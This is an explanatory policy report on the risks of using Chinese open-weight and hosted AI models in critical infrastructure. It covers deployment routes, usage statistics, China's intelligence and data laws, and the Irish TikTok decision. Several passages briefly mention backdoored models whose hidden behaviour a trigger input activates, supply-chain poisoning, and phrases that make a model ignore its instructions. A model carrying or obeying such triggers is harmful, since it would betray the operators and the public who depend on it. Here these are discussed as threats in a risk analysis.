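# Chinese AI models in critical infrastructure and the reach of China's intelligence law

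## How Chinese models reach infrastructure operators, and the argument for restricting them

Several governments restrict AI models from companies based in the People's Republic of China (PRC), such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They give two reasons. The legal reason is that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so Beijing might make a developer or a cloud company hand over what its customers type. The technical reason is that someone might use a PRC-origin model, or the service around it, to compromise the systems it runs in. The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek.

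The worry is greatest for critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, telecommunications and hospitals. A water company has office IT for email, billing and documents. It also has operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and chlorine dosers. A leak from the office network exposes secrets and loses the company money, but a bad command to the operational technology can cut off a town's water.

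A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) distinguishes closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, from open models, whose developers publish them. Most "open" models are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented computers, but the training data and code may stay private. Instead of running a model themselves, users can send prompts over the internet to a hosted service, where the model runs on someone else's computers.

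A company can offer the same model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on its own hosted service on 23 October 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, anyone who wanted to use the model had to send their prompts to a service. After that, they could download it and run it on their own hardware.

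### Four ways to run the same model

A water company that chooses a Chinese open-weight model can use it through the developer's own service in China. Staff open the app, or the company's software sends requests through an API (a connection by which one program calls another), and the text goes to the developer's servers. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model could hold up to 100,000 words of questions, background documents and earlier conversation, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). The developer also decides which version of the model answers, and can change it overnight.

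The company might instead rent the model on a Chinese-owned cloud abroad. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all sell computing outside China, so the prompts could sit on a server in Frankfurt owned by a subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. Much of the legal dispute is about whether the server's location or its Chinese ownership matters.

Because the weights are public, a US- or European-owned cloud can run the same model without the developer taking part or receiving any prompts. Cursor, an American company that makes AI programming tools, built on a Chinese open-weight model and used the US host Fireworks to run it during training, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese press account of a survey of American firms. One reason a developer might allow this is a shortage of computers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its previous model, Kimi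 K3, in July 2026, because it could not keep up with demand. Publishing the weights lets the model spread on other people's hardware, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Finally, the water company can download the weights, copy them to its own servers and disconnect those servers from the internet. The prompts then stay in the building. Nobody in China can alter the installed model, but it also gets no repairs unless the company fetches a new file. This is fairly easy with small models. Many models with fewer than ten billion weights fit on one good workstation, and models of that size account for about three quarters of the downloads tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The largest Chinese models run to a trillion weights and need racks of specialised chips.

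The weights can be identical in all four arrangements. Running a model on offline servers may resolve concerns about who reads the prompts, but it doesn't resolve concerns about what the developer trained into the weights.

An operator may also not know which arrangement it has. Fedasiuk describes American software developers who build DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen into their products by sending requests to servers in China. A water company that buys a maintenance planner from one of these developers is using the Chinese service without having chosen it.

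### What the operator gives the model, and what the model can do

The least risky use is summarising maintenance logs. An engineer pastes in two years of entries and asks which pumps fail most often. The answer goes to a person, who can ignore it. The input matters more, because the logs show which stations are fragile, which parts have no spare and which contractors have access to the site.

Using a model to write control code brings it a step closer to the equipment. Waterworks run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that follow rules such as "start the pump when the tank falls below two metres". The engineer has to describe the station to the model to get a usable program. The code then goes into operational technology after whatever review and testing the company does. This happens even if the model runs on a disconnected server, because a person transfers the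 code.

An agent is a model with tools that let it open files, query databases and run commands until it has finished a task. At a water company it might read sensor data, create work orders and buy parts. With wider permissions it might adjust the pumps, and then no person checks each output before it takes effect.

Agents also send far more text to whoever hosts the model, because at every step they usually resend the earlier instructions, files and results. OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models, measures usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agent request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like human users. Agents sent 79% of all tokens on the platform in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

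### How widely firms use Chinese models

None of the usual adoption figures covers infrastructure operators specifically, and each measures something different. Fedasiuk gives the most quotable one, that Chinese models went from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports closely matching numbers from OpenRouter's records, which are probably the source of Fedasiuk's. On that one platform, the weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13% over the year. So the 30% looks like a peak on a single marketplace rather than a share of the world's AI work.

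Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has grown a lot since. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they carried 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The other three, all American, carried 19 trillion. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* reports that Chinese models took more than 30% of US companies' tokens on the platform every week from early February 2026 to the summer, peaking at 46%. The average over the twelve months before that was 11%.

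But OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms and companies' own servers, as Yicai Global notes. A water company would most likely use one of those routes. The figures also don't show where the data went. Several hosts often offer the same model on OpenRouter, so a token counted as Chinese may have been processed entirely in California.

Chinese models have a much smaller share of the market when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley investment firm, published a survey in November 2026 of 400 decision-makers at American companies. Of the money these companies spent on open models, 89% went to Chinese ones, including 61% for Kimi alone. These figures circulated widely in China. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that open models account for only 4% of what American firms spend on models. Chinese models therefore account for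 between 3% and 4% of total spending, and some of that money goes to American companies that host them.

观察者网 puts open models' share in the same survey at 19%. The two numbers are consistent if the 19% is a share of tokens. Open models cost these firms about $0.13 per million tokens on average, and closed ones about $0.70. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for roughly 4% of spending.

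Fortune (2026) reports that among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, 6.1% of those that buy AI paid for a platform serving open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

Of these measures, only download counts include models that run on disconnected servers. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, compared with 723 million times for American ones. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. These totals come from Lambert and Brand, who acknowledge the measure's weaknesses. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a utility that downloads a model once and runs it for five years adds only one.

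The nearest thing to evidence about sensitive sectors is a remark in 许's article about LaunchLemonade, a platform that provides AI agents to regulated industries. Claude and ChatGPT led on the platform in mid-2026, but GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the top five. This makes use by infrastructure operators plausible but does not show how common it is.

### Why firms choose them

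Most accounts of why companies adopt Chinese models start with price. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, had an AI bill larger than its payroll when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Lindy, the cost of running its models fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. Luong compares two models that scored equally on one index of ability in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Chinese models are not always cheaper, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

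Chinese models also offer control, because their developers generally publish under permissive licences that let a company run a model, retrain it on its own records and build products on it. The American companies Coinbase and Shopify have both deployed Chinese open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). Control may matter more than price to an infrastructure operator. Closed models normally come only as a hosted service, so a water company that wants its AI off the internet, the most cautious way to run it, has to pick an open-weight model. The best of those are Chinese, and so come from the suppliers that governments trust least.

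Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models.

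An operator that wants downloadable weights and refuses Chinese ones therefore gives up about three months of progress by this measure. Raschka's method leaves out models that laboratories keep private, so the gap to the frontier is probably larger, but that does not affect the comparison between Kimi and Ergo. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Three months is a short delay for a company that replaces its pumps every twenty years, but it may matter more to one that wants an agent to finish long tasks without supervision.

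### The argument for restriction

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Its competitor OpenAI (2025) made an early case for restricting Chinese models on 13 March, in proposals to the White House for a national AI plan. OpenAI compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment Washington had spent years trying to keep out of mobile networks. It saw "significant risk in building on top of DeepSeek models in critical infrastructure", because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. It added that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data. Among other measures, it proposed a ban on Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks in the countries closest to the United States.

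The submission discusses the two dangers together in one paragraph, without distinguishing between customers who use DeepSeek's service and those who run a downloaded copy. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, treats the dangers separately, as "supply chain poisoning" and "intelligence collection". He also objects that Chinese models help criminals and undercut American companies, but a water company's choice of model hardly affects either problem.

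For an operator of critical infrastructure, the argument for restricting Chinese models depends on five premises, which must all be true of the same model in the same use.

1. **The Chinese state can compel the supplier.** The supplier may be the developer, or a Chinese company that hosts the model. The usual authority is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. The state might demand customers' data, or a change to the model.

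2. **The compulsion reaches the data or the model where the operator uses it.** An order in Beijing achieves nothing unless the supplier can carry it out. It might hold the prompts on its own servers, have remote access to servers elsewhere (the ability to read data or operate a system over a network), or control the updates. It might also have altered the weights before publishing them. This premise needs a separate answer for each of the four ways of running a model.

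3. **That gives access to something valuable.** For an intelligence service this could be a record of a network's weak points, or the staff and contractors who can enter a site. For a military planner it could be the means to stop the pumps during a crisis.

4. **The operator cannot reliably detect or prevent misuse.** A customer of a hosted service cannot watch what happens on the host's computers. A customer with the weights has billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. Fedasiuk's concern is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular input appears, since a model with one can pass the standard safety tests. The premise also covers ordinary precautions, such as separate networks, human review and narrow permissions for agents. It holds that these are not enough.

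5. **Restriction costs less than the risk.** The costs include higher prices, weaker models and the work of replacing what operators have already installed. They grow with the breadth of the rule. Fedasiuk shares the fears behind the other premises and still rejects a general ban, which he considers unenforceable and harmful to American developers, because copies of the models are available from dozens of sites and thousands of derivatives have no tie to China's security services. He would have AI providers disclose where they process and store data, and would bar federal contractors from models that process it within reach of a foreign adversary.

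## China's National Intelligence Law and what it requires of companies

Western governments that restrict Chinese AI models usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as proof that Beijing can compel a supplier. Some read the article as requiring every Chinese company, anywhere in the world, to spy on request, while Huawei's lawyers read it as a limited duty that applies only within China. Several of the law's other 31 articles, and a handful of other Chinese laws that deal directly with data, would matter more to an AI developer in Hangzhou than Article 7 does.

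### What the law contains

China's legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. It was the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Article 5 assigns this work to the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence, but the law does not name the specific services.

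Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. How much a company must do depends on what the quoted phrase means. On a narrow reading, a company has to help only where another statute sets out a specific duty. On a broad reading, it has a general duty to do what the agencies ask, provided the help itself is lawful.

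The secrecy clause is clearer. A developer that received a demand for a foreign customer's prompts probably could not tell the customer. Article 29 allows up to fifteen days' detention for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work, and prosecution in serious cases.

Article 14 gives intelligence agencies a power corresponding to this duty. In Du and Yu's (2020) translation, they "may require" organisations and citizens to give necessary support, assistance or cooperation. Some English versions use "request", which sounds much milder. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

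Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to use the "necessary" methods and channels to work at home and abroad. Article 11 requires them to collect information about foreign organisations and individuals who endanger China's national security and interests. A foreign water company's list of failing pumps hardly fits that description, but it fits better under Article 2, which also gives intelligence work the broader purpose of informing major national decisions.

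Article 16 lets intelligence officers who have approval and show their credentials enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files. At an AI company, those files could plausibly include stored prompts. Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment. They must return what they requisition and pay for any damage.

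Article 28 penalizes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, and the authorities can issue a warning, detain them for up to fifteen days, or prosecute if the obstruction amounts to a crime. These penalties apply to individuals, and the article sets no fine for companies. It does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction.

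The law contains protections. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. A company can also complain about an agency under Article 27, but the complaint goes to unnamed "relevant authorities", and the article does not suspend the agency's demand while the complaint is pending.

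The law does not require a court order. Article 15 calls for "strict approval procedures" before the agencies use technical surveillance, but it leaves the procedures to other state rules, and no article gives a judge a role in them. The law also contains no express right to refuse, and it does not define intelligence work, so a company cannot tell from the text which demands fall outside it. Within a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended".

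The law also lets intelligence agencies seek help without compelling it. Article 12 allows them to set up "cooperative relations" with organisations and entrust work to them, so an agency could offer a developer a partnership. Article 9 provides for rewards for major contributions, and Article 25 for compensation for losses.

### Laws that deal with data directly

The Cybersecurity Law more plainly requires companies that run networks to provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. This requirement moved from Article 28 to Article 30 when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026)). A company that hosts a model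 for customers is almost certainly a network operator under the law. Article 23 also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, although these logs need not contain prompts.

Article 2 limits the law to networks within the People's Republic, regardless of where the customer is. If a water company in Ohio sends prompts to a server in Hangzhou, Article 30 covers the server's operator, but the text of the article would not apply if the same Chinese company ran the server in Frankfurt. The CSET translators say the Chinese term for "within" the country means the mainland, so a data centre in Hong Kong counts as outside.

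The 2026 amendments extended the Cybersecurity Law's reach over conduct abroad. The old Article 75 held foreigners liable for attacks on China's critical infrastructure that had grave consequences. Its replacement, Article 77, covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, with sanctions such as asset freezes where the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 77 does not require anyone to hand over data held outside China, such as in Singapore or Frankfurt. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, confirms that operators' duties and the territorial limit in Article 2 have not changed.

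Article 24 forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs, which on its face would make it illegal for a developer to hide a backdoor in a model. But Article 2 also restricts this ban to networks within China. If that limit prevents Article 30 from applying in Frankfurt, Article 24 may not protect customers there either.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, comes closest to what many outsiders think Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is. Article 35 of the Data Security Law applies when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow a strict approval procedure, and the organisations holding the data "shall cooperate" (China Daily's English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The article is reasonably clear about which agencies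 can demand data and for what purpose, but approval comes from within the state, without a court.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without Beijing's approval. The Chinese lawyers Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) drew their clients' attention to this ban when the law came out. The ban also affects customers of Chinese AI services. If an American court wanted a developer's records to find out who had read a utility's prompts, the developer might have to break Chinese law to produce them.

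The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, defines espionage to cover much more than state secrets. The definition includes stealing or illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). When state security officers investigate suspected espionage, Article 32 requires people and organisations to provide truthful information and forbids them to refuse. This explicit ban on refusal, which the National Intelligence Law lacks, applies only to espionage investigations.

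The wide definition also makes Chinese suppliers harder to check. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, points out that ordinary due diligence can turn up information the Chinese state regards as sensitive, which discourages both Chinese and foreign companies from looking closely. If a utility asks a Chinese AI company how it handles government demands, the company's staff take a legal risk by answering.

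Article 18 of the 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces, decryption and other help in preventing and investigating terrorism. The decryption duty adds little for a hosted model, because the host has to read the prompt to answer it. It matters more for a cloud company that stores a customer's encrypted files, though the company can decrypt them only if it has the keys.

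A 2021 rule gives the state information about software flaws rather than customers' data. A company in China that learns of a security vulnerability in its own network product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the rule among those currently in force. The ministry may therefore learn of a flaw before the company has fixed it, and long before a water company abroad has installed the fix. The software that runs a model, or an agent that a Chinese developer sells with it, would fall under the rule if it counts as a network product. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a weakness in the model's weights, such as one that lets a particular phrase make the model ignore its instructions.

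In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into software all over the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. It did so even though the 48-hour reporting duty did not clearly apply, since Log4j was not Alibaba's own product.

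### The dispute over the law's reach

Huawei commissioned the most detailed defence of the narrow reading, a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. In May 2018 it submitted the opinion to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was considering whether to keep Huawei equipment out of subsidised networks. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put four of Zhong Lun's claims to other lawyers: that no law lets the authorities demand backdoors, that Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests, that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China are beyond the law's territorial jurisdiction, and that agencies may demand help only for clear and specific goals.

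The claim about backdoors is the strongest in Zhong Lun's opinion, because no Chinese statute mentions them. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, nevertheless called the argument "disingenuous" because it does not address how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Other lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a demand for data stored in China. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said that it could not refuse. For AI companies, this suggests that the opinion is fairly persuasive about orders to alter a model but of little help to a customer whose prompts are stored on a Chinese server.

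The safeguards look weaker in practice than on paper. A partner at a Chinese firm, speaking to Yang anonymously, knew of no company that had gone to court over such a demand and said China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare in China, so the lack of precedent is normal. Even if that is right, foreign customers have no example of a safeguard working.

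Donald Clarke, a professor at George Washington University, wrote more than ten single-spaced pages on the opinion in March 2019. A blog post, *Huawei*, quotes him as saying he did not "find it convincing". He concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But he also pointed readers to a statement by Jacques deLisle, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, that largely supports Huawei.

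*Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech-based project that studies China, challenges the independence of Zhong Lun's opinion. One of the opinion's two authors was a Communist Party member, and Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the party risk disbarment or prison. Huawei also promoted a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, which called Zhong Lun's analysis sound. But Clifford Chance stated that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law and that its review was not a legal opinion on it. These points don't refute Zhong Lun's reasoning, but they do mean that a customer should not treat the opinion as disinterested advice.

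The broad reading of Article 7 relies heavily on one short memorandum by a Swedish law firm, Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). The memorandum notes that the Cybersecurity Law applies "within the territory" of China, while Article 7 contains no such limit. A draft of the National Intelligence Law had listed the bodies it covered, including enterprises and public institutions, but the final version replaced the list with "all organizations". The firm infers from this that the legislature wanted a catch-all term that would include a whole corporate group and its foreign subsidiaries. It adds that international law sometimes lets a state regulate the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered on its territory.

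In the memorandum, the firm states that it worked from an English translation, applied principles of international law, and did not try to interpret the statute within China's own legal system. Others tend to leave out these caveats when they cite it. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) draws on the memorandum in finding that the law "could reasonably permit" Beijing to compel Huawei's American subsidiary. Carlsson's account of subsidiaries follows the same argument and links to the same document. All three sources give the broad reading, but they are not independent analyses of Chinese law.

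The argument from silence also has a weakness, because China's legislature can write foreign reach into a law when it wants to, as it did in Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law. The Ethnic Unity and Progress Law of 2026 also extends to organisations and individuals outside China, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network. In the National Intelligence Law, Article 10 expressly covers the agencies' work abroad, but Article 7, which sets out the duty to help them, has no matching words. Lawyers can fairly argue from this that the duty applies only within China. The FCC answered such arguments by saying that the law is vague where one would expect a limited law to be specific, and that Huawei's interpretation cannot bind the Chinese government.

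Jeremy Daum, the editor of the translation site China Law Translate, thinks both sides pay too much attention to the text of the National Intelligence Law. He argues that the state's power over companies is what matters, and that the law did not create it. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, similarly told Yang that the question of territory is "a red herring", because a company that refuses the state will face consequences whatever the law provides. According to the FCC order, the state's means of pressure include control of subsidies, influence through unions, and threats. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's digital research group, finds that foreign ownership alone is no security threat, but that China's combination of legal and extra-legal power over companies based there is unique.

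Daum's approach seems the most useful for someone choosing a supplier. If he is right, a contract clause promising to resist Chinese demands is worth little, and so is a legal opinion on Article 7. Amending the article would not change much. A buyer would need to know how much the supplier has to lose in China and what its staff there can access. The drawback is that informal power has no clear limits, so it can be used to justify suspicion of any company with Chinese ties, and a company has no obvious way to disprove that suspicion.

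### Four test cases

Even Zhong Lun does not put a Chinese parent company, such as a Hangzhou developer that keeps customers' prompts on Chinese servers, outside the National Intelligence Law. The agencies would not need that law anyway, since Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 35 of the Data Security Law both apply. The lawyers disagree only about what else the state could order. Zhong Lun denies that it could demand a backdoor, and would presumably say the same of hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Clarke believes the state could get a backdoor. Daum thinks a developer's ability to refuse matters more than the wording of any statute, and a company whose staff, offices and licences are all in China has very little ability to refuse.

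Suppose the company's Singapore subsidiary runs the model in a local data centre. In Zhong Lun's view, the law would not apply to the subsidiary. Mannheimer Swartling sees three ways the law could still reach it. The law might cover the subsidiary directly as part of a Chinese group. It might cover Chinese citizens who work there. Or the agencies might ask the parent, which is undisputedly in China, to instruct the subsidiary, and the parent could replace managers who refused.

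The third way is the most important because it can work even if Zhong Lun is right about territory, though it may still fail. China can claim that its law applies in Singapore, but its officers cannot search the Singapore office, and the local directors may commit an offence under Singapore law if they comply. However, if engineers in Hangzhou have remote access to the Singapore servers, the parent can read the prompts itself without instructing the local directors.

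Mannheimer Swartling concludes that the law could apply to Chinese citizens working abroad, such as an engineer in Virginia employed by an American cloud company that hosts Qwen, although complying would often break local law. Zhong Lun, in its opinion, rejects this reading for Huawei's employees outside China. In practice, as Carlsson points out, the state's hold on the engineer probably depends more on whether the engineer has family or property in China than on which reading is correct. She adds that giving up Chinese citizenship does not guarantee protection, citing Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who Chinese authorities insist has taken back his Chinese citizenship.

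This risk depends on the person, so it would be the same if the engineer were working on an American model. Limiting who can read customers' data would reduce the risk for every model the company hosts, while banning PRC-origin models would not reduce it. Citizenship is a poor guide to who is under pressure, and a rule based on it would treat many innocent people as suspects.

The last case is a foreign company with an office in China, such as an American software firm with engineers in Shanghai. Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson both conclude that the law covers the Shanghai office but not the American parent. A subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders, so the intelligence agencies cannot use the company's chain of command as they could in a Chinese group. They can still put pressure on the people in Shanghai. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023)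 warns that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts.

The exposure depends on what data the Shanghai staff can access. If they can read the firm's customer records worldwide, an American company selling an American model could be more exposed to Chinese demands than a European utility that runs Qwen on a disconnected server. Unlike a Chinese developer, the foreign firm can leave China. The FCC mentions Google, which closed its Chinese search engine after the government pressed it to censor results.

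### What is known of actual use

None of these lawyers and agencies cites a public case in which China used the National Intelligence Law to obtain a foreign customer's data or to alter a product sold abroad. Yang reported in 2019 that the law was untested in this area. The best-known example of a company handing over data involved Yahoo, an American company, and a user in China. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in 2005, twelve years before the law was passed.

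The case supports the common view, held by Carlsson and Sinopsis among others, that the law wrote down what the state was already doing. American suspicion also predated the law. The House intelligence committee investigated Huawei and its competitor ZTE in 2012 and concluded that Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to cooperate with the state. It did not conclude that either had breached American security. In *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, Rao (2025) examines why China chose to legislate for powers it already had, and treats such statutes as signals.

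There is better evidence of routine cooperation inside China. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, puts content reported by the cyber police into a special queue for priority review, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok A Threat to U.S. National Security*. This shows a working relationship between a technology company and the police, but it concerns content moderation, which is very different from passing a foreign utility's files to an intelligence service.

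Sceptics think the accusations go well beyond the evidence. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2022) calls claims of espionage by Huawei "vague and poorly substantiated". It also disputes that the party controls private companies through its committees inside them, finding that companies mostly use the committees for their own commercial purposes. The number of private firms with such committees fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019. The FCC took the opposite view of the committees, citing complaints by Western companies that the committees had "guided" Chinese affiliates. The FCC also relied partly on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

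The lack of public cases is weak evidence either way. Article 7 requires secrecy, so a successful demand would probably not become public. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a demand, except by leaving China. By contrast, customers can see that American companies sometimes resist their government's demands. Microsoft, for example, fought a demand for emails stored in Dublin and won on appeal, before Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act.

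China's government denies that it makes such demands abroad. According to Sinopsis, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Chinese institutions do not require companies to install backdoors. Huawei has insisted that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work. Hoffman and Kania (2018) contrast this denial with the text of Article 7 in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*.

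The most careful official statement came from Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, on 4 March 2019. Zhang accepted that organisations and citizens have a duty to assist national intelligence work, but said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. If Beijing keeps to this, it will not order a subsidiary to break Singapore's law. But this is a statement of policy that no court could enforce against Beijing. It also concerns what companies do abroad, so it gives little assurance about data that is stored on a foreign server but accessible to staff in China, the situation that the Irish data regulator examined at TikTok.

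## The Irish decision on TikTok and remote access from China

On 2 May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025), or DPC, announced fines of €530 million against TikTok, mainly because employees in China could read European users' personal data on servers in other countries. The central question was whether Chinese law endangers data stored outside China if staff inside China can open it, which matters just as much for AI services. This was the first enforcement action over data transfers to China, and the first about remote access rather than storage, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025).

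TikTok has its main European establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) led the inquiry for the whole European Economic Area (EEA), which is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the inquiry arose from the DPC's ordinary supervision of TikTok, during which it learned that staff in China had access to data stored elsewhere. The DPC opened the inquiry in September 2021 and sent a draft decision to the other EEA data protection authorities in February 2025. The Dutch, French and German regulators commented on the draft and none objected, according to the DPC's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), so the reasoning has support beyond Ireland.

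### The test for sending data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only if the data stays protected. The simplest way to meet this condition is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects data well enough. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have one, but China does not.

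Without an adequacy decision, a company can rely on Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires "appropriate safeguards". Most companies use standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. The contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the clauses alone do not protect the data from a government that can override the recipient's promise.

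The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this weakness in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, ruling that data exported under the clauses must keep protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The exporting company must examine the destination country's law and practice and, where the clauses fall short, add supplementary measures such as encryption. If it still cannot guarantee equivalent protection, it must stop the transfers.

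No regulator approves these transfers in advance. The company has to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" the protection, according to the summary of the decision (Data Protection Commission, 2025), and a transfer made without doing so is unlawful. Placing the burden of proof on the company decided most of the case against TikTok.

### Why reading data from China counts as a transfer

The decision covers the period from 29 July 2020 to 17 May 2023. During that time, TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, and employees of its parent group, ByteDance, accessed some of it from China.

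When an engineer in Beijing opens a record stored in Singapore, the server sends a copy, which the engineer's computer must hold at least briefly to display. The original stays in Singapore, but a readable copy now exists in China. The DPC therefore found that remote access led to European data being processed on computers in China.

PPC Land's *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer* calls this a landmark ruling. Bateman, a privacy commentator, found it less surprising, noting that European regulators' guidance after *Schrems II* already supported the same conclusion. TikTok itself had described the remote access as transfers to China and had signed standard contractual clauses to cover them. The dispute was over whether Chinese law could apply to the data while someone in China was viewing it.

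### TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law

TikTok could use the clauses only if it assessed Chinese law. Its assessment covered privacy rules, the authorities' access to data, regulatory supervision, individuals' rights of redress and international treaties. TikTok concluded that parts of the Chinese legal system ruled out a finding of essential equivalence. The laws it considered included the National Intelligence Law and China's statutes on cybersecurity, counter-espionage and terrorism.

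This is a striking concession from a Chinese-owned company, but TikTok conceded only that Chinese law protects data less well than EU law does, not that it would let Beijing take European users' data. A country can fail the equivalence test because it gives foreigners no effective way to challenge surveillance, even if its agencies seldom use their powers.

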